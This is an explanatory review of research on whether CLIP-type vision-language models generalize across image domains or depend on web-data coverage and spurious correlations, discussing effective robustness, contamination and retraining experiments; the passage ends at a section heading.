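# Whether web-scale vision-language models generalize across domains or rely on broader spurious correlations

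## The question and the terms it needs

Vision-language models are machine-learning models trained on images paired with text. The best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned images from the web. Given a list of categories in ordinary words, CLIP sorts pictures into them. It does this well on photographs and on many sketches, paintings and clip-art images, where the image classifiers of the 2010s did much worse. Many multimodal chat models, which take images as input and answer in text, use CLIP-type image encoders, so whatever explains CLIP's accuracy is relevant to them too.

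Researchers disagree about the explanation. CLIP may have learned features that identify a dog in any medium. Its training set may instead have contained so many drawings of dogs that new drawings resemble ones it was trained on. Or CLIP may rely on incidental cues, such as a lawn or a leash, as earlier classifiers did, but use more of them. The difference matters most for images unlike anything in the training set, where features that identify the object anywhere would still work but familiarity with many other pictures might not help.

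### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021), consists of two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Radford and colleagues trained the two networks together on captions instead of a fixed list of categories.

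Each training step starts with a batch of $N$ = 32,768 image-caption pairs. The encoders compute a vector for every image and every caption, and the program rescales each vector to length one. It then computes the cosine of the angle between every image vector and every caption vector, which fills a table of $N$ rows and $N$ columns. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cells on the diagonal pair an image with its own caption, and the other cells, more than a billion of them, pair an image with the caption of a different image.

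Training pushes the diagonal cosines up relative to the rest. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine between image $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$ for a positive number called the temperature. The contrastive loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

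The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$, out of the $N$ captions in the batch. The second is the probability that it assigns to the right image for caption $i$. If all the cosines were equal, the loss would be $\ln N$, about 10.4, and it approaches zero as the probabilities of the right matches approach one. A low temperature magnifies small differences between cosines. Radford and colleagues started the temperature at 0.07, let training adjust it, and kept it from falling below 0.01.

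This formula treats objects like any other visible property. A model can lower the loss by using any property that helps it pick out the right caption. For a photograph captioned "polar bear on the ice", the ice can be as useful as the bear.

### Classification without labelled examples

Training produces a measure of how well a picture and a text match. To turn it into a classifier, a researcher writes a prompt for each class, such as "A photo of a polar bear.", and the text encoder converts each prompt into a vector. The image encoder does the same for the test picture, and the classifier chooses the class whose prompt vector has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's vector. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has not been trained on the test's own labelled images.

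The same cosines yield probabilities. For an image $x$ with vector $v(x)$, and a class $c$ whose prompt has the vector $t(c)$, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, give the formula as

$$P(c \mid x)=\frac{e^{\cos(v(x),\,t(c))/\tau}}{\sum_{c'}e^{\cos(v(x),\,t(c'))/\tau}}$$

It is the image-to-caption half of the training loss, with class prompts in place of captions.

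A small change in the cosines can reverse the result. In an invented example with only two classes, a photograph of a polar bear on snow has a cosine of 0.30 with the prompt for "polar bear" and 0.27 with the prompt for "arctic fox". At a temperature of 0.01, the scores are 30 and 27. The odds depend only on the difference between the scores, so they are $e^3$, or about 20 to 1, and the probabilities are about 95% and 5%. (At the starting temperature of 0.07, the same cosines would give only 61% and 39%.) If the same bear is on grass, and the new background shifts the cosines to 0.27 and 0.28, the probabilities become 27% for polar bear and 73% for arctic fox. A change of 0.04 in the gap between the two cosines is enough to reverse the answer.

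If a pencil-drawn style instead lowered both of the original cosines by 0.05, the probabilities would stay at 95% and 5%. A feature of the picture can therefore change the answer only if it changes the cosine with one class's prompt more than with another's.

The term "zero-shot" can mislead, because the training set may still contain thousands of pictures similar to those in the test. Radford and colleagues argued that a zero-shot model should be less able to exploit patterns peculiar to one test collection, because it never trained on that collection. They cautioned in a footnote that it can still exploit spurious correlations shared by the web data and the test.

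### Domains and two kinds of generalization

A domain is a group of images that share a style or source, such as photographs, sketches or microscope images. The boundaries between domains are often unclear. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) separates natural images from renditions by texture. It counts an image as natural if it keeps fine-grained texture, as photographs and good computer renders do, and as a rendition if its texture is flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and clip art. Collages and images that are mainly text go into a third, ambiguous class.

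A few image collections recur in this research. ImageNet, the usual training set for image classifiers in the 2010s, is a set of labelled photographs. Its standard version has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of the same classes, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of some of them. DomainNet covers the same classes in each of six domains: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and rough doodles (Quickdraw). LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. Researchers use it to train their own CLIP models because OpenAI has not released its training set.

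ImageNet and LAION differ in content as well as size. Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled a sample of images by hand, trained classifiers on the labels, and ran them over a version of LAION-400M without near-duplicates, which has about 200 million images. With the classifiers at a strict setting, at least 7.9% of these images, or about 16 million, were renditions; a looser setting gave 13.9%. For ImageNet's training images, the figures were 0.4% and 1.2%. Even on the strict count, this version of LAION has roughly three thousand times as many renditions as ImageNet. The test sets were also mixed, with at least 5% of the images in ImageNet-R and in several parts of DomainNet belonging to the opposite domain.

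Domain generalization is accuracy on a domain absent from training, while compositional generalization is accuracy on a new combination of things that each occurred in training. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2025) gives an example. If a model is trained on photographs of cats and dogs but no sketches, its accuracy on sketches of dogs measures domain generalization. If the training set also includes sketches of cats, but still none of dogs, the same test measures compositional generalization. LAION contains millions of renditions, so testing an ordinary web-trained model on sketches cannot measure domain generalization. It measures compositional generalization at best, and often not even that, because the training set may include sketches of the same object.

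*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (Lyou, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of domain generalization, in which the training data come from several source domains and the test data come from another domain. The distribution of images, $P(X)$, changes between domains, while the relation of label to image, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays fixed. For example, a drawn apple looks little like a photographed one, but the right label for both is "apple".

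### Spurious features

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it comes from chance or a third variable rather than a causal link. Machine learning researchers rarely use this definition. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed the literature, starting from a sample of 65 papers, and found very few that relied on causal theory. Researchers instead asked whether a feature was relevant to the task, whether it carried over to unseen data, whether a human would use it, or whether using it could cause harm.

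These tests can give different results. Bell and Wang point out that tides correlate with brightness at night only because the moon affects both, yet a model could use one to predict the other quite well. In their more worrying example, from medicine, a system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognize a metal token that technicians place on the patient. Technicians at different hospitals placed the token in slightly different positions, and its position helped to predict how common the disease was.

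In image recognition, a spurious feature can be defined more narrowly as one that goes with a class in the training data but does not define it, as snow goes with polar bears. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, states explicitly that such a feature can occur with more than one class. Snow also appears behind arctic foxes, so it does not determine the label. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the correlation may not hold when the images change. In its photographs, one CLIP model recognized 97.62% of polar bears on snow but 70.91% on grass. While the correlation holds, a spurious feature raises accuracy, so a test set in which every polar bear stands on snow cannot show that a model relies on the snow.

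### Three accounts of CLIP's accuracy

According to the invariance account, CLIP classifies images by features that identify the object in any domain. The first evidence for this is CLIP's high effective robustness, which means that its accuracy on a shifted test set is higher than that of baseline models with the same accuracy on the reference test. The account allows CLIP's image vectors to contain information about style, and they do. Lyou and colleagues found that these vectors carry substantial information about an image's domain as well as its class, while the vectors of text encoders carry almost no domain information. They conclude that image vectors pass spurious cues on to any model trained to imitate them. Extending this conclusion to CLIP's own zero-shot answers requires a further step, because information about style, such as pencil strokes, can change an answer only if it matches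 some class prompts better than others.

On the coverage account, CLIP does well on a domain because its training data included that domain. Radford and colleagues discussed this strategy as a limitation. CLIP would avoid the problem of new domains by training on a collection so varied that "all data will be effectively in-distribution". They called this assumption naive and gave MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, as a counterexample. CLIP reached only 88% accuracy on MNIST, less than a simple statistical model working on raw pixels. When they searched the training set, they found almost no images like those digits.

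A training set can cover a test domain without containing copies of the test images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues distinguish sample contamination, where the training data include near-copies of test images, from domain contamination, where the training data include images from the same domain as the test, copied or not. Deleting every near-copy of a test sketch from the training data still leaves millions of other sketches.

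On the correlation account, CLIP still relies on spurious features, but it uses more of them and draws them from a wider range of images than earlier models did. A larger dataset is not necessarily less biased. Wang and colleagues argue that the usual test sets target the shortcuts of ImageNet classifiers and can miss CLIP's, because web data contain their own correlations.

Coverage and correlation can both explain the same model's behavior, since coverage concerns which images were in the training set and correlation concerns which features the model learned from them. Suppose a training set contains ten thousand drawings of polar bears on blank paper and a million photographs of polar bears on snow. A model trained on it could recognize new drawings by the bear's outline, because the training set included similar drawings, and still depend on snow to recognize polar bears in photographs.

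A model may also be invariant to style without being invariant to background. Web captions use the words "polar bear" for photographs, cartoons and soft toys, so features that survive a change of style help the model match each of them to its caption. Far fewer pictures show the animal on grass, so training puts little pressure on the model to ignore the snow. Snow also makes a few classes more likely than the rest and can therefore change the model's prediction, whereas a pencil-drawn style is compatible with almost any class. Good scores on sketches are therefore weak evidence that a model is invariant to background.

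The accounts come apart when a researcher changes one thing and holds the rest fixed.

| Change | Invariance account | Coverage account | Correlation account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a style from training | Little loss on that style | Large loss on that style | Loss if the cues that worked in other styles are missing from this one |
| Move an object to an unusual background | Little loss | Loss if that pairing was rare in training | Large loss, with errors towards classes that usually go with the new background |
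| Apply a new distortion | Little loss while the object's own features remain visible | Large loss unless training included similar images | Loss if the distortion destroys the cue, little if the cue survives |
| Reword the prompt, same meaning | Same answer | Worse answers if captions seldom used the new wording | Answer shifts towards scenes that usually go with the new words |

Removing a style from the training data is the most direct way to test invariance against coverage. Placing an object on an unusual background separates coverage from correlation less well, because a polar bear on grass is a rare pairing and also lacks its usual cue, snow. The kind of error can therefore be more informative than the size of the drop in accuracy, which may also have other causes. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the accuracy losses on Wang and colleagues' photographs mainly to differences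 in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar classes, and much less to background.

The accounts concern what CLIP takes from the picture and apply to the wording of the prompt only by extension. Wording has its own row because it can cause failures on its own. *From What to How* (2025) traced more than 220 failure cases in CLIP models to ambiguous class names such as "crane", compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", lettering inside the picture, and spurious visual cues. CLIP resisted spurious cues better than linear classifiers but did significantly worse when the class name was ambiguous or the picture contained text.

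## Scores of released models on shifted test sets

OpenAI's 2021 CLIP paper popularized the invariance account by comparing its best zero-shot model with a ResNet-101, a standard 2010s network trained on ImageNet. Both models classified 76.2% of ImageNet's own test photographs correctly, but their accuracy differed widely on images from other sources.

| Test set | Contents | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference in points |
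|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Web photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by ImageNet's procedure | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | Household objects at odd angles and in odd places | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that are hard for ImageNet models | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

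The ImageNet-A row exaggerates CLIP's advantage. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50, a smaller network of the same family, had misclassified, so a ResNet-101 was bound to do badly. The ObjectNet row is more informative because ObjectNet consists of photographs, so the many drawings on the web cannot directly explain CLIP's lead there. The web also has a wider range of photographs than ImageNet, however, and that might explain it.

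Later encoders have closed much of the remaining gap to a perfect score. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya et al., 2025) reported zero-shot scores of 92.6% on ImageNet-A and 88.2% on ObjectNet for the largest of Meta's image-text encoders. Some older benchmarks leave no room for improvement. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito et al., 2025) tested an openly released CLIP model on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches from seven classes. The model scored 97.0% without fine-tuning (further training on labelled images), compared with 97.2% for a model fine-tuned on images from all four domains. Differences this small can come from mislabelled test images as easily as from better features, which is one reason researchers have built harder tests such as LAION-C, a set of distortions that are rare on the web.

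### Effective robustness

A model that is better at recognizing objects in general will usually be better at recognizing sketched ones too, so a raw score on sketches doesn't measure robustness alone. The CLIP paper therefore used a measure from Taori and colleagues, who compared many ImageNet models on seven shifted test sets in 2020. They found that a model's accuracy on ImageNet predicted its accuracy on the shifted sets well. The relation is close to a straight line when both accuracies are on the logit scale, where $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

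Effective robustness is the distance of a model from that line. Write $a_{\text{ref}}(m)$ for the accuracy of model $m$ on the reference test, here ImageNet, and $a_{\text{shift}}(m)$ for its accuracy on the shifted set. The slope $w$ and intercept $b$ come from a fit to the baseline models, and $\sigma$ is the inverse of the logit, which turns the prediction back into an accuracy:

$$\text{ER}(m)=a_{\text{shift}}(m)-\sigma\big(w\cdot\operatorname{logit}(a_{\text{ref}}(m))+b\big)$$

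To calculate CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNet-R, we can assume for simplicity that the baseline line has a slope of 1 and runs exactly through the ResNet-101. The ResNet's ImageNet accuracy of 76.2% has a logit of 1.16, and its ImageNet-R accuracy of 37.7% has a logit of −0.50, so the intercept is about −1.67. CLIP has the same ImageNet accuracy, so the line also predicts 37.7% for CLIP. CLIP actually scored 88.9%, so its effective robustness is 51.2 points.

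OpenAI's researchers then trained a logistic regression classifier on CLIP's image vectors, using ImageNet's training labels. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ImageNet but fell by 4.7 points to about 84.2% on ImageNet-R. For a model with 85.4% on ImageNet, the simplified line predicts 52.5% on ImageNet-R, so effective robustness drops from 51 points to about 32. Most of that drop comes from the higher ImageNet score, which raises the prediction, and the rest comes from CLIP's slightly lower accuracy on renditions.

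Accuracy also fell by 3.8 points on ObjectNet, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch and 1.9 on ImageNet-A, but it rose on ImageNetV2, whose images most resemble ImageNet's. Averaged over all seven sets, the adapted model had only about as much effective robustness as the best earlier ImageNet models. Adapting the model with a few labelled images per class gave a result between those of the unadapted model and the model adapted on the whole training set.

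Only the classifier on top of the image encoder changed in this experiment, so high effective robustness depends on the classifier as well as the image features. CLIP's features evidently contain information that helps on ImageNet photographs but not elsewhere, and a classifier trained on ImageNet labels will use it. The researchers asked whether the 9.2-point gain came mainly from spurious correlations and said they had no confident answer.

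The choice of class names also affects CLIP's scores. An ImageNet classifier has no class for "person", so Taori and colleagues pooled its predictions for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. CLIP can use the prompt "person" instead. Writing prompts for each test set's own class names raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through gains on a few sets whose classes match ImageNet's poorly. This part of CLIP's advantage comes from its flexible list of classes, not from how it handles a change of style.

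### Models with different training data

The baseline is a fair standard only if the models have similar training data. Suppose two models both reach 76% on photographs, but the one trained only on photographs gets 25% on sketches, while the one trained on both gets 60%. By the formula, the second model has about 35 points of effective robustness, yet it has not generalized to any new style. CLIP compares with ImageNet models in a similar way, because web collections contain many renditions.

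Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) proposed a correction in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. They used more than one reference test, so that each model's own kind of training data has a test to represent it. With one test from ImageNet and one from web data, the prediction becomes

$$\operatorname{logit}(\hat a_{\text{shift}})=w_1\operatorname{logit}(a_{\text{ImageNet}})+w_2\operatorname{logit}(a_{\text{web}})+b$$

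In the invented example, the second model would do much better than the first on a reference test that included sketches. The formula would then predict a higher score for it on the shifted set, so its apparent robustness would shrink or vanish. Shi and colleagues found that the robustness gains of CLIP-type models shrank in this way.

This result removes the main statistical evidence that CLIP is special, but it does not show that the coverage account is correct. A model with truly invariant features would do well on both the web test and the shifted set, so the corrected formula would predict its high shifted score too. The correction is also hard to apply to OpenAI's own CLIP, because the web test should come from the same source as the training images, which OpenAI has not released.

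### Images that pretraining had already matched to their labels

Another approach is to keep the model fixed and sort the test images. Researchers in domain generalization usually fine-tune a CLIP model on labelled images from several source domains and test it on a domain they left out. Teterwak and colleagues asked how much of the final accuracy the model already had before fine-tuning. They used five standard benchmarks: PACS, DomainNet, VLCS (photographs from four collections), OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles) and TerraIncognita (wildlife pictures from automatic cameras).

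They first tested a simple version of the coverage account. For each test image, they searched LAION-400M for the most similar training image and checked whether high similarity went with a correct answer after fine-tuning. The relation was weak, which counts against the idea that one close match in the training set is enough. However, the measure compares CLIP's own image vectors, which OpenAI's researchers had found poor at detecting near-duplicates because they give almost perfect similarity to different soccer balls or to two flowers of the same species. The measure may therefore count a sketch of a ball and a photograph of one as close neighbors.

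The cosine between the test image and the prompt for its correct class, measured before fine-tuning, was a much better predictor of accuracy after fine-tuning. Accuracy rose from almost zero at the lowest values to almost perfect at the highest. Teterwak and colleagues split the benchmarks at a cosine of 0.21, where accuracy begins to climb steeply, though they acknowledge that the exact threshold is subjective. Before splitting, they removed images with a cosine below 0.15, including 12.41% of VLCS, because a hand check had found too many wrong labels among them. They also removed the few images above 0.4, which often had the class name written in them.

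They then compared ten fine-tuning methods and two combinations of methods. These are the average accuracies over the five benchmarks:

| Model | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood, the best single method | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| MIRO with MPA, a combination of older methods | 84.1% | 57.2% |
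| Fine-tuning on all domains, including the tested one | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood, MIRO and MPA all limit how much fine-tuning can change the model, either by tying it to the original CLIP or by averaging its weights during training. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such limit, and it left the model worse than it was before fine-tuning. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly preserve what pretraining achieved and learn few new features that carry over to other domains.

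The model in the bottom row of the table had labelled examples from the tested domain, so it did not have to generalize to a new one, but it still lost 15 points on the poorly aligned images. Some of these images are just difficult. A fairer measure is the gap between CLIPood and this model, which is 6.3 points on well-aligned images and 18.7 on poorly aligned ones. Much of the larger gap comes from the wildlife cameras, where CLIPood recognized 19.9% of the poorly aligned images and the model with labelled examples recognized 83.2%. Without that benchmark, the gaps shrink to 0.4 and 7.6 points, though the gap is still larger on poorly aligned images.

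The names Teterwak and colleagues give the two groups, "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining", can also mislead, because the split does not depend on whether similar images were in the training data. An image can have a low cosine because its style is unfamiliar, because the object is small or because the scene contains other prominent things. The researchers found signs of the last two causes. Poorly aligned pictures of cars in one collection often showed historical architecture, and poorly aligned pictures of beds tended to show whole children's rooms. On every benchmark except the wildlife pictures, images with larger objects tended to have higher cosines. Clip art, however, fell mostly into the well-aligned group, as one would expect if CLIP had trained on a lot of it.

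### Distance from ImageNet, in pictures and in words

The standard benchmarks cover a narrow range of subjects. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, fine-tuned a small CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on 33 datasets, including handwritten digits, car models, satellite pictures and tissue slides. They scored each dataset's distance from ImageNet by averaging an image part and a text part.

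For the image part, a separate statistical model calibrated on ImageNet photographs estimated how far the new images were from those photographs. For the text part, Son and colleagues combined the dataset's class names and ImageNet's class names into one list and had CLIP distribute its probability across the list for each image. The text score is the total probability CLIP gave to the dataset's own names. It is high when ImageNet has no good name for what the images show, and zero when the two sets of names are identical.

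The combined score had a correlation of −0.756 with the change in accuracy from before fine-tuning to after it. Son and colleagues describe this as a correlation with performance, but datasets far from ImageNet lost more accuracy and did not necessarily have low accuracy. The correlation was −0.099 for the image part alone and −0.608 for the text part alone. Taken at face value, these numbers mean that the unfamiliar look of a dataset hardly predicts how much fine-tuning will reduce accuracy, while unfamiliar class names predict it fairly well.

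The true contrast may be sharper, because the image and text columns in the published table of scores appear to be swapped for every dataset except the ImageNet variants. Handwritten digits have an image distance of 12 and a text distance of 97 in that table, but 93 and 40 in the matching table for a second model, from which Son and colleagues had tried to erase certain styles. If the columns are switched back, the correlation with the published accuracies is about −0.78 for class names alone and +0.15 for images alone, and the combined score predicts accuracy no better than class names alone.

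The individual results fit this reading. Accuracy fell from 52.2% to 20.0% on car models, from 80.2% to 50.3% on dishes of food, and from 60.1% to 30.8% on flower species. All three datasets consist of ordinary photographs, but most of their class names are missing from ImageNet's list. On wildlife pictures from one automatic camera, which look unlike typical web photographs, accuracy rose from 4.8% to 32.3%. Training on a fixed list of 1,000 classes seems to have made CLIP worse at recognizing classes outside the list. This forgetting is little evidence of whether the original model's features were invariant to style.

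### Fields that the web covers thinly

If coverage matters, a web-trained model should do badly in fields with few captioned pictures online. OpenAI's researchers found an early hint of this when they trained the same CLIP design on two collections of equal size, one from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Average zero-shot accuracy was almost the same, at 29.6% for the Flickr model and 30.0% for the other, but on flower species the Flickr model scored 48.6% and the other 21.7%. The researchers guessed that this was because hobby photographers take a lot of pictures of flowers.

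Scientific and medical images are further from ordinary web content. In tests by Son and colleagues, CLIP without fine-tuning recognized 99.5% of the photographs in PACS but only 50.2% of tissue slides with two possible labels, which is no better than chance. It scored 16.5% on satellite images covering 62 types of land use. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains*, a survey by Li, Li and colleagues (2025), also lists satellite images among the data that these models handle poorly without adaptation.

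*MicroCLIP* (Ruan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five general image-text encoders on fluorescence microscopy images, in which a glowing marker shows where a protein sits inside a cell. The task was to name both the part of the cell and the cell line (the laboratory strain the cells belong to), with 59 possible combinations. Random guessing would score 1.7%. OpenAI's CLIP scored 3.0%, and the others, which included SigLIP 2 and a version of the Perception Encoder, scored between 1.4% and 3.3%.

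The images do contain enough information for the task. Ruan and colleagues took the encoder that scored 1.4% and trained it further on about 2.5 million captioned microscopy images and some general web images. The resulting model, MicroCLIP, scored 98.5% on new images of the same 59 combinations, so the model's design and training objective evidently did not cause the earlier low score.

MicroCLIP did worse as the test images became less like its training data. It scored 67.7% on compositional generalization, where it had seen the cell part and the cell line separately but never together. It scored 34.1% on cell lines absent from its microscopy training images. On images from an outside collection it scored 36.5%, even though there were only 13 classes, and the best general encoder scored 22.5%. Training on all the microscopy images instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy on new combinations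 from 60.4% to 67.0% but lowered accuracy on the outside collection from 40.9% to 37.3%.

These are the developers' own tests, and the conditions favored their model. The prompts followed the template that MicroCLIP was trained on, and the general encoders were not tested with wording that might have suited them better. A general encoder may also fail because it cannot interpret the name of a cell line, even if it represents the image well. Ruan and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-6, a multimodal chat model. It correctly explained what cytosol (the fluid inside a cell) and SiHa cells are and described an image of them reasonably well, but then named the wrong structure and the wrong cell line. With ten options to choose from, GPT-6 was right on 12 of 30 images of combinations from MicroCLIP's training set and 10 of 30 images of new combinations, while MicroCLIP was right on 30 and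 27. The samples are tiny, but GPT-6 did beat the 10% expected from guessing.

The microscopy scores fit the coverage account well, since the same kind of network fails without relevant training images and succeeds with them. We cannot tell from them whether what the training data lacked was the look of the images, the names of the classes or the link between the two. High scores are just as ambiguous, since all three accounts can explain CLIP's 88.9% on ImageNet-R if its training set contained renditions.

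## Retraining models without the tested style

To tell the three accounts apart, researchers have to control the training data, so they need to train new models instead of testing released ones. They did this in four studies between 2022 and 2024, narrowing the question from whether the training data matter at all to whether CLIP needs drawings to recognize drawings.

### Captions, training method or images

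OpenAI's CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, any of which could have made it more robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the prompts at test time and the contrastive loss. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images. Training on a random subset of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but hardly changes its effective robustness, which is its accuracy on shifted tests beyond what its ImageNet score predicts.

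To isolate the effect of captions, the researchers needed one set of images with both captions and class labels. Many of ImageNet's photographs came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. For 94% of these images, the text contained the class name. They trained one model on the images and captions, as in CLIP, and another with the same image network on the images and class labels. On most shifted tests, the two kinds of model had roughly the same effective robustness, well below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder, trained on 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

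Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing most of the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of 14.8 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP does become more robust. They started with an image encoder trained on the images alone with SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to match two altered versions of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. This classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two had similar effective robustness.

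Prompts and the contrastive loss did not explain the difference either. In more than a hundred trials with different prompts, some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering ImageNet accuracy. Mixing the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect. Other contrastive methods applied to ImageNet's images produced little or no effective robustness. That left the kind of training images as the main cause.

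Fang and colleagues attributed CLIP's robustness to a "more diverse training distribution". Their experiments show that the choice of images matters, but not which property of the images is responsible. Flickr's variety may lead a model to learn features that work anywhere, or Flickr may contain more pictures like those in the tests. The models were also weak, so a benefit from captions would have been hard to detect. The best one trained only on the recovered captions reached 31.5% on ImageNet and about 3% on sketches. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes that these experiments covered only low accuracies and describes the source of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

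### Mixing sources of images

If diversity itself makes a model robust, adding a second source of images should help, or at least do no harm. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues tested this in *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) with six collections of 5 to 15 million captioned images each. The images came from Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and two broader web crawls, LAION and Conceptual Captions.

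No source was best on every test. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch, while models trained on the Reddit collection, which is mostly photographs, had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet's photographs of household objects. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the others on ImageNet-R. If training on one source produced generally robust features, models trained on it should have led on most of the tests. This pattern fits the coverage account better, although the comparison does not show which images were responsible.

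Nguyen and colleagues then trained a model on 7.5 million image-text pairs from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION. Its effective robustness was between those of models trained on 15 million pairs from either source alone. As they changed the proportions, effective robustness moved smoothly from one source's level to the other's. Training on all 30 million pairs gave the same result as the half-and-half mixture, so having less data from each source did not cause the intermediate robustness. The researchers call this effect dilution, and they also derived it in a simple mathematical model.

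They also averaged the outputs of two models, one trained on Flickr and the other on LAION. The averaged outputs had the same effective robustness as a single model trained on an equal mixture of the two sources.

Mixing the datasets diluted effective robustness, though a mixed dataset can still produce a more accurate model if it is larger. This dilution is hard to reconcile with the idea that variety alone leads to features that work in any domain. The experiments did not test what happens when a style is missing altogether, because the researchers mixed whole collections without sorting them by style.

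### Removing near-copies of test images

Training on LAION might help models on sketches simply because LAION contains the test sketches. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) checked for this contamination and found near-copies in LAION-400M for 1,553 of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch, or about 3%. ImageNet's training set had near-copies of only 18. By contrast, ImageNet's own test photographs had 70 near-copies in LAION and 1,336 in ImageNet's training set. Neither training set contained any of ObjectNet's images.

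So few copies could not explain CLIP's lead on sketches, but images can be very similar without being copies. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the similarity of two images by the cosine between their CLIP image vectors. A LAION-trained CLIP recognized about 35% of the test sketches that had no close match in LAION and up to 69% of those with a near-copy. Teterwak and colleagues found only a weak relation between similarity to training images and correct recognition, but they looked at individual images after fine-tuning. The 35% and 69% figures are averages over groups of images, and averaging can make a weak relation look strong. The relation also does not show that similar training images caused the correct answers, because plain, typical sketches may be both easier to recognize and more common on the web.

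The researchers therefore retrained CLIP after removing images from a deduplicated version of LAION, which has about 200 million images. Removing the images closest to a test set lowered accuracy on that test far more than removing the same number at random, while removing the most distant images did not lower it. A model trained on the 100 million images closest to six ImageNet-style test sets averaged 50.7% on them, the same as a model trained on all 200 million. Removing the closest images sometimes improved accuracy on handwritten digits and house numbers, so they were not just better training material in general.

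These cuts removed a quarter or more of the data. For their main experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues wanted to remove only the images that gave LAION an advantage over ImageNet. They wrote $s(t,x)$ for the similarity of test image $t$ and training image $x$, and removed $x$ from LAION if, for at least one test image,

$$s(t,x) > \max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z)$$

Suppose the ImageNet photograph most similar to a test sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.6. The researchers would then remove every LAION image with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch, including most of the violin drawings that resemble it. A violin drawn in a very different way could stay, and so could a drawing that resembled none of the test sketches. The researchers also added ImageNet's training images to LAION, so that the closest match to each test image was equally close in both collections.

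For ImageNet-Sketch, this rule removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. ImageNet models with the same accuracy on photographs would be expected to score only about 14% on the sketches. For ImageNet-R, the rule removed 5.7 million images, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. Removing the close matches for all six test sets, 12.4 million images in total, lowered accuracy to 44.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 67.9% on ImageNet-R.

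Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's performance, and that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn more general features. The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. It equalized the distance to the closest training image but not the number of images just beyond that distance. The researchers counted about 8.9 million images in the pruned LAION that were almost as close to a test sketch as the rule allowed, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. A model can learn a lot about drawings from millions of fairly similar images, even if none is a very close match.

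The researchers acknowledged that they had not removed a whole domain, which would require a nearly perfect style classifier, and they were unsure how to treat a tattoo or a small sketch on an object in a photograph. They also left open whether compositional generalization could explain the remaining accuracy.

### A training set of photographs

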